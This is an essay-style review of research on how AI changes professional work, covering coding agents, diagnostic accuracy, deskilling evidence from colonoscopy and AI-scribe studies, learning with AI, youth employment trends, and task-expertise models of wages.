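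Coding agents have become much better since then. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) reports a test in which agents had up to 12 hours to improve working scientific programs. Opus 5.5 beat the experts' versions on 86 of 100 tasks, as measured by tests it couldn't see. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. Other programmers have been slower to adopt it. In February, METR estimated that roughly 4% of saved code changes on GitHub came from Claude Code, one of the main agents. The laboratories have early access to the best models and employees who know how to use them, so it's unclear whether other software companies will follow.

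Using AI to write most of the code doesn't necessarily save most of the time, since somebody may still have to review it. But coding is the task Microsoft's developers most identified with, so it is hard to argue that AI does only peripheral tasks in their profession.

### Minutes saved and better results

AI can add value by saving time on a task whose result stays about the same, as an AI scribe does. It can also produce a better result, or one that nobody had before. The share of the day that a task takes up limits how much time AI can save, but not how valuable a better or new result can be.

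Suppose a professional handles *N* cases a week and gets the central decision right in a fraction *q* of them. A case is worth 1 if the decision is right and *w* if it is wrong. The week's work is then worth

*N* · (*q* + (1 − *q*) · *w*)

A tool that saves time raises *N* by at most the factor 1/(1 − *s·a·r*) from the arithmetic on doctors' notes. A tool that improves decisions raises *q* by an amount that doesn't depend on *s*, the task's share of working time. The table shows how much more the week's work is worth when *N* stays the same.

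| Right decisions, before and with AI | Gain if a wrong decision is worth nothing | Gain if it does as much harm as a right one does good |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 92% | 2.2% | 5% |
| 90% to 95% | 5.6% | 12.5% |
| 80% to 90% | 12.5% | 33% |

AI scribes saved enough time for clinicians to see about 2.4% more patients. For a doctor who diagnoses 90 of every 100 patients correctly, getting about two more right would add as many correct diagnoses as seeing 2.4% more patients, even if she spends only a minute or two of each visit deciding what is wrong.

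She gets this benefit only if she changes her mind when the AI is right and she is wrong. If she always trusts herself, *q* does not change. If she abandons correct diagnoses because of the AI, she loses value at the same rate, so mistakes in core work also do more harm than a badly drafted email.

The gain from better decisions is also limited. If a professional decides correctly a fraction *q* of the time and wrong decisions are worth nothing, perfect decisions would multiply the value of the work by 1/*q*. For a lawyer who already gets 99% of standard contracts right, that is a gain of only about 1%, and saving her time would be worth more. Better decisions add the most value where professionals often fail, as with the hard medical cases, or where the work has no natural limit on quality.

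Choosing experiments is a short task with large effects. A researcher might take an hour to pick an experiment that occupies expensive computers for days. If AI's 2.3-fold advantage in *TasteVal* carried over to a real laboratory, $10 million of computing would yield as much as $23 million does when a human expert chooses the experiments. A study that measured only the time spent choosing would miss this gain.

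Minutes saved can't measure the value of a wholly new result. Mathematicians could have spent an hour less on email every day and still not solved the ten open problems that OpenAI announced. Chandra and colleagues mention an especially famous case, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, which carried a million-dollar prize and which AI agents solved in September 2026. Few professionals work on problems of that kind, but a physicist who can get a day's calculation for $2.33 will probably also try calculations that she would never have thought worth a day of her time.

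### What predicts where AI does well

AI has done better on theoretical physics than on police reports, roughly the opposite of what we would expect if it were good only at peripheral work. To predict where AI will help, it is more useful to ask whether someone can check the answer and whether the AI has the information it needs than whether the task is core or peripheral.

| Task | Core or peripheral | Can someone check the result? | Does the AI have the information? | What researchers found |
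|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics calculation | Core | Yes, against a known number | Yes, mostly published | 49 of 50 correct |
| Choosing experiments for a set problem | Core | Yes, by the final score | Yes, in the problem | 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt |
| Diagnosing a simulated patient | Core | Yes, against the published diagnosis | Yes, on request | 83% correct, against 36% for doctors |
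| Judging research proposals | Core | No, only against other opinions | Mostly | 60% agreement with experts |
| Police report | Peripheral | Only slowly, against memory or footage | Partly | No time saving detected |

When answers can be checked, developers can train a model by rewarding correct ones, and users can easily reject wrong ones. An agent can also test its own work and try again, as the coding agents did during their 12 hours.

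The table probably makes AI look a little better than it is. Researchers can only score a task if they can tell right answers from wrong ones, so most benchmarks consist of checkable work. A lawyer's advice about whether to settle a case may take years to prove good or bad, and nobody has a set of 50 such problems with known answers.

Chandra and colleagues found that losing internet access made little difference to most systems, presumably because they had already memorized much of the physics literature. AI therefore has ready access to published knowledge, however specialized, but not to private knowledge, such as why a company wrote its software in a certain way or what a patient's abdomen felt like.

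METR's later data give little support to the common view that this kind of private knowledge explains its early result. Some of the new recruits worked on smaller and younger projects, where an outsider should have less to learn, yet they gained less from AI than the returning developers. This may not mean much, because so many tasks are missing from the study.

The need for physical presence is partly a version of the same problem. An AI system can interpret an examination finding but can't examine the patient unless someone carries out the physical steps for it. Surgery and mopping the operating room floor both stay with people because they require manual work throughout, which has little to do with how much judgment they require.

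Legal responsibility determines whether anyone may use an AI's result without a qualified person's approval, but it doesn't affect how well the AI does the task. An AI system could therefore be better than most doctors at diagnosis and still save them very little time, if they have to work through each case again before signing. Checking notes already takes up much of the time that AI scribes save, and a diagnosis can take longer to check than a note.

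### Is there a lasting human core?

People who accept all of this may still think that professionals will keep a core of judgment, accountability and trust. Chandra and colleagues argue this about judgment in physics. A physicist has to construct a theory, ask the right questions of it, and turn those questions into calculations, so a concrete problem with a checkable answer comes late in the process. In their experience, agents asked to suggest new problems dwell on details that people would find uninteresting. Agents are also bad at switching from a problem that is too hard to an easier one that is just as interesting. The researchers say they can't quantify these impressions and don't offer them as predictions.

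On *TasteVal*, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Improvement in the models' final scores has not sped up in the same way, so the trend is less clear than the efficiency figures suggest. But both measures are rising, and a year or two ago many researchers would have said that judgments such as choosing experiments should be left to humans.

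AI developers are also trying to measure the harder kinds of judgment. Wenbo's blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* describes how one laboratory picked out moments from real research sessions when the researcher took a wrong turn. A model saw only the work up to that point and proposed the next step. Another model, which had information about how the session turned out, then judged whether the researcher's step or the model's was better. This test is unfair to the researchers, since it includes only their mistakes. Even so, it gives the laboratory a result to improve on, and AI usually acquires a skill soon after developers can measure it.

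Accountability is a better reason to keep a professional involved. It requires her to be able to tell whether the core work is good, but not to do it herself. Law firm partners, for example, have long signed work that juniors did. Etingof (2026), a mathematician at MIT, advises students to keep up with the mathematics in anything they discuss with AI and to check whatever they use in a paper. Mathematicians can often check work they didn't do because following a proof is easier than finding one.

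A doctor may have no quick way to check an AI system's diagnosis. If the system names a rare disease she would never have considered, she can order a test for it, but often no single test will settle the matter. A professional who signs off on work she can't judge is accountable only in the sense that people know whom to blame. An insurer or the software's maker could take the blame instead, if the law allowed it.

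Trust has two parts that AI will affect differently. People may doubt that an AI system is competent, and a good record should gradually change their minds. But a patient may also want another person to tell her she has cancer and stay in the room afterwards, and more accurate software won't make her want this any less. Physicians who would hand over diagnosis to spend more time with patients seem to be counting on patients wanting a human presence. Providing it is less clearly core work than diagnosis by the expertise test, but it may be a doctor's most central work by the identity test.

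Choosing goals also looks safer from AI than judging how to reach them. Suppose a patient can have a year of life with a harsh treatment or eight good months at home. An AI system might predict both outcomes better than her doctor, and perhaps predict which she will choose. But neither the AI nor the doctor has the standing to choose for her, so that limit protects the patient's role in the decision much more than the doctor's. A doctor can help her work out what she wants, but doctors will find out from their patients whether they prefer to have that conversation with a person.

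## What is lost when routine work is handed over

A professional who signs off on AI's work has to be able to judge it, and she may have learned to do so through routine work. A lawyer who has read hundreds of ordinary contracts will notice an odd clause, and experienced accountants caught AI errors that their juniors accepted. If peripheral work trains people, helps them think or keeps their skills fresh, someone who delegates it loses these benefits, and measuring only the minutes saved misses that loss. This argument is fairly convincing when applied to novices, but much less so for experienced professionals.

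### How novices learn from simple tasks

In their classic *Situated Learning* (1991), the anthropologist Jean Lave and the educational theorist Etienne Wenger argued that people learn a trade by taking part in it, starting with small jobs that are useful but carry little risk. They called this "legitimate peripheral participation". For example, tailors' apprentices in Liberia began by hemming and sewing on buttons, then sewed whole garments, and learned to cut cloth last. A bad cut wastes the cloth, unlike a badly sewn button, which can be redone. By the time apprentices had to cut, they had handled many finished garments and knew how the pieces fit together.

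In Lave and Wenger's account, "peripheral" describes the learner's position in the group. Simple tasks teach her something if they let her see the rest of the work, but many don't. In some American supermarkets, apprentice butchers did plenty of peripheral work running the wrapping machine, but learned little about butchery from it because they couldn't watch experienced butchers cut meat from there.

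The same distinction applies to professional work. A junior lawyer learns how real companies word their agreements from reading 100 boxes of contracts, but not from labeling the boxes. A junior doctor writing a discharge summary has to decide what mattered during the patient's stay, but she learns almost nothing from waiting on the phone for another hospital's records.

Novices can miss the chance to learn a skill when experts no longer need their help. Matthew Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2019) compared open and robotic surgery at American teaching hospitals. In open surgery, the surgeon needs help, so the trainee holds tissue out of the way, suctions blood and stitches, and gradually takes on more. A surgical robot lets one surgeon control several instruments from a console. Trainees therefore spent much of the operation watching, and many qualified without becoming good at robotic surgery.

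A minority of trainees became good at robotic surgery, but by means their hospitals didn't officially approve. They specialized in robotics early, at the expense of their general training, spent many hours with simulators and recorded operations, and sought out chances to operate with little supervision. The surgeons taught less, without having set out to, because they no longer had to rely on trainees, who were slower and made more mistakes.

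With these surgical robots, trainees lost the simple assisting tasks that used to lead to operating, which is a surgeon's core work. Junior lawyers could lose document review in the same way. The robots are not AI, and although Beane's research is good evidence that this can happen, it can't show how often AI has the same effect.

### Tasks slightly beyond a worker's ability

Economists have a more precise version of the argument. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, model workers who gain skill from tasks that require more than they can currently do. With a single skill, their equation becomes

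next period's skill = (1 − δ) · *h* + Σ ℓ · *g* · e^(−λ*g*)

Here *h* is the worker's current skill and δ is the share of it that fades. For each task, ℓ is the share of her time it takes, and *g* is how far its requirements exceed her skill. If she can already do the task, *g* is zero and she learns nothing from it. The factor e^(−λ*g*) reduces her learning when a task is much too hard, and a larger λ makes the reduction steeper. She learns most when *g* equals 1/λ.

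AI can simplify a task, which means lowering the skill it requires. The table shows how much a worker would learn if she spent all her time on that task, assuming λ is 1 and AI lowers the requirement by one point.

| How far the task exceeds her skill | Learning without AI | Learning with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (she has mastered it) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.27 |

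A doctor who has written 20,000 notes has little to learn from the next one. When AI helps with a task, a junior who is almost ready to do it alone loses the most learning, because AI removes the difficulty that was teaching her. But AI can also bring a task that was far too hard within a beginner's reach. If AI takes over a task entirely, the worker learns faster if she spends the freed time on tasks that stretch her, and more slowly if she spends it on tasks she has already mastered.

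Althoff and Reichardt predict that average skill will fall, partly because workers have less reason to build skills when AI simplifies their tasks. They used language models to estimate how much AI would simplify each task, so the size of this effect is quite speculative.

Their model also assumes that employers assign tasks to maximize current output and ignore what workers learn. Workers would find it hard to enforce a promise of instructive work. The assumption describes Beane's surgeons fairly well, though real employers sometimes invest in training.

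### Writing as thinking

Routine writing could also help people who are already trained. A doctor who writes "cough for three weeks, no fever" may realize that she forgot to ask about weight loss. The article *AI Scribes* describes the clinical note as a "cognitive artifact" that supports reasoning, because a clinician who writes one has to decide what matters and test her hypotheses. This is an old idea in medicine. The Medical Republic's *Does using AI change how doctors think?* recounts that the physician Lawrence Weed designed the widely used SOAP format for notes to encourage doctors to show their reasoning.

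There is very little direct evidence that scribes harm clinical reasoning. No trial seems to have compared the diagnoses of doctors who write their own notes with those of doctors who edit a scribe's draft. *AI Scribes* calls the question underexplored. It mentions a study in which experts judged that about one in six AI-drafted assessments before anesthesia would harm clinical decisions. The figure is worrying, but it concerns the quality of the drafts, not what doctors lose by not writing them.

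Talwalkar, Wright and colleagues (2026) report the closest experiment in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe*. In it, 47 first-year medical students at Yale wrote up a practice patient, read an AI scribe's note of the same visit, and submitted a revised note. Raters who didn't know which version they were reading scored the clinical assessment almost the same on average before and after revision (79.3 and 78.7 out of 100). The only notable change was a lower score for the patient's main complaint, probably because the AI notes often left out how long the symptoms had lasted.

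The students had done their thinking before they saw the AI's note, so the experiment can't show what happens when the AI goes first. Talwalkar and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest it may explain why the AI had so little effect. Of the 12 students with the weakest original notes, nine improved, while eight of the strongest students got worse. Some of this is probably chance, because people with unusually low or high scores tend to score closer to the average next time.

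Doctors' own accounts give some support to the idea that writing helps memory. In *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* (Huang, Jelich and colleagues, 2026), five of 17 family doctors in the Toronto area said they remembered patients less well when they used a scribe. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, an evaluation in England, reports that a few clinicians found AI summaries worse than their own notes at helping them remember an earlier visit. This could matter when a doctor opens the chart six months later and has to work out why she didn't order a scan.

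These numbers are small. Having to say things aloud for the scribe also encourages a different kind of thinking. A doctor who explains to her patient why she doubts it is pneumonia has put her reasoning into words, even without typing it. Ten of the Toronto doctors thought speaking aloud helped patients understand. In England, some clinicians felt it reinforced good practice, though others found it disruptive.

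The argument also applies only to the parts of the note that require judgement. A doctor could write the assessment and plan herself and leave the rest to the scribe. She would save somewhat less time but still do most of the thinking.

### Do experts lose their skills?

The best-known study of skill loss concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that in late 2021 introduced software for spotting these growths. The software was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

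Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a potentially precancerous growth, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopy patients. After it was introduced, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it, a drop of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they had already learned the skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the software and paid less attention without it.

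But the clinics also got busier, doing 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period compared with 795 in the first. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the patients may have differed in ways that adjusting for age and sex didn't capture. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could affect the result a lot.

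The results with AI also raise doubts. Doctors who used the software in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before it was introduced. That difference wasn't statistically significant after adjustment, but if the software helps, as many trials have found, the rate should have risen. Either the doctors lost so much skill in a few months that the software couldn't make up for it, or something else at the clinics changed. The second explanation seems more likely, though both could be partly true.

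A newer Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least five millimeters.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
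|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their rate was higher afterwards than at the start, but the difference disappears after accounting for which doctors did the examinations. Experienced doctors' results barely changed.

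The trial can't rule out a moderate loss. For experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors did their last examinations an average of 17 months after their first, time in which they might normally have improved. If AI slowed their learning, that could explain why their results stayed flat.

The two studies also tested different situations. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that skill may dip while people use AI and recover once they stop. That would be reassuring for a clinic whose software breaks down for a month, but less so for patients who are seen on a day without AI.

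Sánchez (2026) reviews research on AI and clinical reasoning in *Augmentation or erosion?* and cites only the Polish study as direct evidence of lost skill. He treats that study as a reason for further research, not as proof, which seems right. The Norwegian trial, which the review doesn't cover, further weakens the case for lasting skill loss.

Spotting growths is core work for these doctors, so neither study shows that delegating peripheral work erodes expertise. A doctor who stops writing notes might get worse at writing them, but she'd be unlikely to forget how to find an adenoma, because she still examines patients all day.

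### Consultants who handed over a whole task

People who delegate core work also differ in how much of the thinking they give away. Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI* summarizes research by Steven Randazzo and colleagues on more than 200 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, who all did the same strategy task with AI. The researchers sorted them into three groups:

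- **Cyborgs** (60%) worked back and forth with the AI throughout. They checked its answers, argued with them and asked for new analyses.
- **Centaurs** (14%) did the main analysis themselves and used AI for specific help. One asked for the formula for a market's growth rate and then did the calculation in Excel.
- **Self-automators** (27%) pasted in all the data and got an answer in one or two exchanges. Of this group, 44% accepted the AI's output unmodified, and the rest made only superficial edits.

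About one consultant in eight submitted the AI's work unchanged. Centaurs gave the most accurate recommendations. According to the researchers, centaurs also strengthened their expertise in the subject, while cyborgs learned more about using AI and self-automators gained neither skill.

The consultants chose their own way of working, so the centaurs may have been more accurate because they already knew more. A single task is also too short to show whether anyone's expertise grew or declined. Still, someone who pastes data into a chat window and forwards the answer probably learns little about strategy. A consultant who did this for a routine memo might lose nothing, as the researchers acknowledge, but one who did it for every client would get very little practice in judgement.

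### Fewer jobs for young workers

Juniors can't learn from routine work if nobody hires them to do it. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses American payroll records to compare jobs more and less exposed to AI. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. There is no such difference among experienced workers.

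Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Employment also fell for young workers in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and written procedures. It grew for experienced workers in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice. We would expect this pattern if AI were replacing the work juniors used to do while learning from their seniors.

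Economists dispute whether AI caused the gap. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google attributed an earlier version of the findings to higher interest rates. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* responds that the gap kept growing long after rates had peaked. But the paper concedes that the gap shrinks after accounting for education, that some of the trends began before generative AI, and that the gap is larger in its payroll data than in national surveys. It describes its findings as early indicators, not as estimates of AI's effect.

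Research elsewhere has had mixed results. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research notes that other researchers have found similar declines in the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain. In France, the Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. A Statistics Canada study, covered by Head Topics in November 2026, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that much of the decline had other causes.

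These studies counted jobs and didn't measure training, so they can't show how much people learned. A young accountant who is hired may learn little if software does the instructive work, and one who is turned down may learn the same skills at a smaller firm or in another occupation. The studies also can't yet show a shortage of experienced people, because someone who didn't get a first job in 2024 wouldn't have become a senior professional until well into the 2030s, and by then AI may have reduced the need for them too.

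The American figures still give reason for concern about training. A firm that wants tacit knowledge but hires fewer of the people who would acquire it can save money by recruiting experienced staff whom other firms have trained, but this stops working once enough firms do it.

### Can people train for this on purpose?

Much routine work teaches little, and people who do less of it have more time for instructive work. Frank Nagle, one of the researchers behind the GitHub Copilot study, argues in Eastwood's *Generative AI changes how employees spend their time* that replacing junior workers is short-sighted because AI can help them build skills and take on more responsibility sooner. He also warns against giving AI all the basics, noting that children still learn arithmetic even though they will have calculators.

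Experiments on learning with AI have had conflicting results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarizes several of them:

| Researchers | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin (2026) | Software engineers learned a new programming library | Those with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz and were not significantly faster |
| Contractor and Reyes (2026) | 211 people studied with or without an AI assistant | Those with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test without it, and most of the gain lasted a week |
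| Fan and colleagues (2025) | 117 people wrote essays | ChatGPT improved the essays but made no detectable difference to knowledge gained |

The most likely explanation for the conflict is that people used AI in different ways. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the gains went mostly to people who asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it write text for them lost their advantage once the assistant was taken away. Shen and Tamkin found that engineers who delegated the work learned less than those who stayed engaged. In other trials with 1,222 participants, AI help made people worse at working alone afterwards, mainly those who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

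However, the participants chose how to use AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment with the same problem. People who asked for AI help did worse once it was no longer available, but people who were bad at the puzzles presumably asked for more help. The amount of independent reasoning participants did while they had AI predicted their later skill better than how often they used it.

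Most of these experiments were also short. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that results like Shen and Tamkin's don't establish a lasting loss of skill. It also cites a 2024 study in which AI helped people while they used it but had no detectable effect on their skill afterwards.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) covers a much longer period, following 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. They practiced on a website that didn't restrict AI, and Yao checked who qualified for contests that banned it. The results suggest that the contests admitted people who used AI alongside their own practice and screened out those who used it instead of practicing. Both groups' work with AI could look the same, so an employer who judges juniors only by their finished work may not notice who is learning. The employer could find out by occasionally asking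 them to work without AI.

Medical educators have proposed ways to preserve what trainees learn from routine work. *Re-Centering Clinical Documentation in the Age of AI Scribes* warns of "never-skilling", in which trainees delegate a task before they have learned it, and recommends giving them AI scribes only after they can write good notes themselves. *From authoring to editing* argues that trainees will spend their careers reviewing AI drafts, so schools should use simulated cases to teach reviewing as a separate skill. The proposals are compatible, and a student who has written notes will probably be better at noticing what a draft leaves out.

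One small trial supports keeping human teachers involved. *ChatGPT-4o with faculty guidance outperforms AI-only and traditional learning in ultrasonography training* randomly assigned 45 first-year residents in China to study with textbooks and medical websites, with ChatGPT alone, or with ChatGPT and a weekly hour in which a senior doctor went through the AI's answers and corrected them. The last group did best. The hour with the doctor replaced an hour of self-study, so extra study time doesn't explain the result.

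This trial compared ways of studying, and no experiment here compares juniors who learn through routine work with juniors who have AI do it and get planned training instead. Even if planned training works as well, firms would have to pay for it. Clients used to pay for the hours junior lawyers spent reviewing documents, so the firm earned money while its juniors learned. It can't bill anyone for the time a partner spends explaining what the software missed.

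## How removing core or peripheral tasks changes pay and job boundaries

When software takes over some of a profession's tasks, it can change what the remaining work pays, how many people do it, and what juniors learn. Economists have usually predicted these effects from how many of a job's tasks a machine can do. Autor and Thompson argue that it also matters whether the machine takes the hard tasks or the easy ones, and data on American pay and employment since 1980 partly support them. Economists have more recently modeled whether the remaining tasks will still form one job, but these models are mostly untested.

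### Expertise as a barrier to entry

In Autor and Thompson's model, who can hold a job depends on the hardest task that machines haven't taken over. Suppose 100 workers are ranked from 1 to 100 by expertise. An accounting clerk's hardest task is finding out why two sets of accounts disagree, which needs level 61, so 40 of the workers can do the job. The clerk also records transactions, which needs level 31. An inventory clerk's hardest task is computing prices, which also needs level 31, so 70 workers can do that job. The rest of the inventory clerk's work is counting and stocking, which anyone can do. Now suppose software takes over recording transactions and computing prices.

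The accounting clerks lose easy work. The same 40 people still qualify, but they now spend all day on the hard part and get more of it done, which tends to raise their pay. The inventory clerks lose their hardest task, so all 100 people can do what is left. People who previously didn't qualify move into the job, and its pay falls.

The model therefore predicts that removing inexpert tasks from a job raises pay and lowers employment, while removing expert tasks has the opposite effects. The fall in employment is only relative to other jobs. In the model, nobody has to leave accounting work when it loses its easy tasks, but employment grows in the jobs that have just become easier.

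Higher pay isn't automatic either. If machines take over a fraction *α* of a worker's tasks, and produce as much of each as she used to, her output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − *α*))^(1 − *α*)

When *α* is a quarter, this is 1.24, because she has a third more time for each remaining task. But in the model the owners of the machines collect a share *α* of the revenue. If the price stayed the same, she would get 75% of 1.24, or 93% of her old pay. She gains only if the machines produce over a third more than she did. Autor and Thompson assume that machines are productive enough for pay to rise, and that customers buy a lot more when a service gets cheaper.

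In the formal model, automation moves steadily from easier tasks to harder ones. Pay in a job therefore rises as machines take over the supporting work, then drops suddenly when they take over its hardest task. A professional who has gained from every new tool so far can't safely assume that she will gain from the next.

### Scoring expertise by the rarity of words

To test these predictions, Autor and Thompson needed to score how much expertise thousands of tasks require. They reasoned that specialists develop words other people seldom use, so descriptions of expert tasks should be full of words that are both rare and confined to one field. "Elasticity" qualifies because it is rare and nearly always signals economics, while "pernicious" is rare but turns up in law, medicine and literature, so it is weak evidence of expertise.

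The scores come from a guide to word use in 60,000 samples of American school and college texts. On its logarithmic scale, "color" scores 61.0 and "luminance" 30.5, so "luminance" is about a thousand times less common. A task's expertise is the average rarity of the words in its description, and a job's expertise is the average across its tasks.

This avoids relying on opinions of a job, but it makes some odd mistakes. A physicist's task of devising procedures for the physical testing of materials looks fairly easy because the words are common. "Mop" looks expert because the word is rare in textbooks. Autor and Thompson correct some of these errors with a list of 3,000 words that fourth graders know, but dental assistants still score well above computer scientists, who earned more than twice as much.

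Across all jobs, though, the score predicts pay quite well. Jobs that scored one standard deviation higher on expertise paid about 18% more in 1980 and 36% more in 2018, and much of this link remains after accounting for workers' education.

Autor and Thompson next identified the tasks each job had gained and lost by comparing a 1977 government dictionary of occupations with the 2018 release of O*NET. The two sources often describe the same task in different words, so the researchers used an OpenAI model to turn each description into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning. They counted a 1977 task as removed if no 2018 task was close to it in meaning, and a 2018 task as added if no 1977 task was close. They chose the cut-off for closeness after checking 600 matches by hand.

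By this method, file clerks lost the task of operating a keypunch machine and gained the task of entering data into computers. Many people would call these the same task done with newer equipment, so some of the measured change in work is probably just a change of machines.

### What happened in 303 occupations

Pay and employment moved roughly as predicted between 1980 and 2018. The table shows how each kind of change in a job was related to its pay and employment, holding the other kind constant.

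| Change in the job | Pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise rises by 0.1 standard deviations | 1.8% higher | 5.1% lower |
| Number of tasks rises by 10% | 3.3% higher | 14% higher |

More tasks seem to act like greater demand for a job, since pay and employment both rise. A need for greater expertise acts like a smaller supply of people who can do the job. The pattern in pay held for both lost and gained tasks, but nearly all the evidence on employment comes from lost tasks.

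These effects account for only a small part of what happened. Changes in expertise alone explain about 3.5% of the differences in pay growth between occupations and 2.3% of the differences in employment growth. The two kinds of clerk that Autor and Thompson use as their main example are unusually clear cases:

| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accounting clerks:** number employed | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −31% |
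| **Accounting clerks:** real hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| **Inventory clerks:** number employed | 0.538 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| **Inventory clerks:** real hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Inventory clerks were the better paid of the two in 1980. By 2018 accounting clerks earned 46% more than they did.

Autor and Thompson acknowledge that saturated demand could also explain the fall in the number of accounting clerks. Businesses need only so much bookkeeping, so if software lets each clerk do more of it, they need fewer clerks. Average pay could still rise if firms kept their best clerks. The researchers couldn't establish how much of the change in pay came from a change in who did the job.

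The number of inventory clerks nearly tripled while their pay fell. A larger supply of people able to do the work fits this pattern better than a change in demand. Saturated demand doesn't explain the growth in their numbers, and rising demand alone should have raised their pay.

The blog post *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* by aleximas argues that even when AI makes workers more productive and better paid, an industry may lay off many of them if lower prices don't bring in enough new business. So far as AI caused the fall in young workers' employment in AI-exposed jobs, the reason could be higher expertise requirements or saturated demand.

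To get closer to cause and effect, Autor and Thompson looked at routine tasks, which computers were good at doing. These made up 66% of the tasks that jobs lost and 17% of those they gained. For each job, the researchers calculated how the expertise it required would have changed if it had lost all its routine tasks. Pay rose where routine work had been the easy part of the job and fell where it had been the hard part.

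The employment result from this test is less robust, because it appears only when the sample excludes four occupations whose employment collapsed, including telephone operators and textile machine operators. These cases contradict the model's assumption that some work always remains for people. They are a small minority of the 303 occupations, but they may be the best guide to what happens when AI can do nearly everything in a job.

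### Which jobs lose their skilled tasks to AI

Anthropic (2026) applied a similar idea to its own data from November 2025. It estimated how many years of schooling each O*NET task requires, then removed the tasks that appeared in conversations with Claude and looked at what was left. Tasks that appeared required an average of 14.4 years, compared with 13.2 for all tasks, so the remaining work was on average less skilled. Some jobs went the other way:

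| Job | Tasks that Claude covers | Tasks that remain | Skill of remaining work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical writers | Working out which material needs revising (18.7 years) | Sketching illustrations (13.6), observing production (13.5) | Lower |
| Travel agents | Planning and selling tours (13.5), working out costs (13.4) | Printing tickets (12.0), collecting payment (11.5) | Lower |
| Real estate managers | Keeping sales records (12.8), comparing rents with the market (12.6) | Securing loans, negotiating with architects, meeting boards | Higher |

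Several teaching jobs also lose skilled work, because Claude covers grading, advising students and writing grants but can't manage a classroom.

Anthropic notes that the expertise model might predict lower pay and more jobs for technical writers and travel agents, and higher pay and fewer jobs for real estate managers. Job growth for travel agents seems unlikely, since few people need an agent to print a ticket. Pay and employment could well both fall, as Anthropic says they have after some earlier waves of automation.

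The estimates are also weak evidence of what employers have changed, because a task can appear in Claude conversations while firms still pay people to do it. Claude succeeded at 66% of college-level tasks by Anthropic's own measure, so somebody still had to catch the failures. Schooling is also an imperfect measure of expertise, since wiring a circuit breaker takes an electrician's knowledge but not many years of formal education. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that use of Claude had broadened to lower-wage tasks, so the skill gap between covered and uncovered tasks may have narrowed since.

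### When a bundle holds together

So far, whoever holds a job has had to do all the tasks that machines leave, but an employer could also split them up. In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) model a job with two tasks, one of which AI can help with. The worker can keep both tasks and use AI for the first, or AI can do the first alone while a person does only the second. Which arrangement prevails depends on the cost of separating the tasks.

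When AI can do one of a job's two tasks, the effect on the worker depends on how hard the tasks are to separate. In a weak bundle, they are easy to separate, so the job shrinks to the other task, and workers lose out if customers don't buy much more at the lower price. In a strong bundle, they are hard to separate, so AI makes the worker better at her job, but she still does both tasks and keeps her share of the revenue. Searching contracts for a particular clause was a weak part of a junior lawyer's bundle because software could do it and pass on the results. Handling travel receipts is harder to separate from the traveler's job because only she knows why she spent the money.

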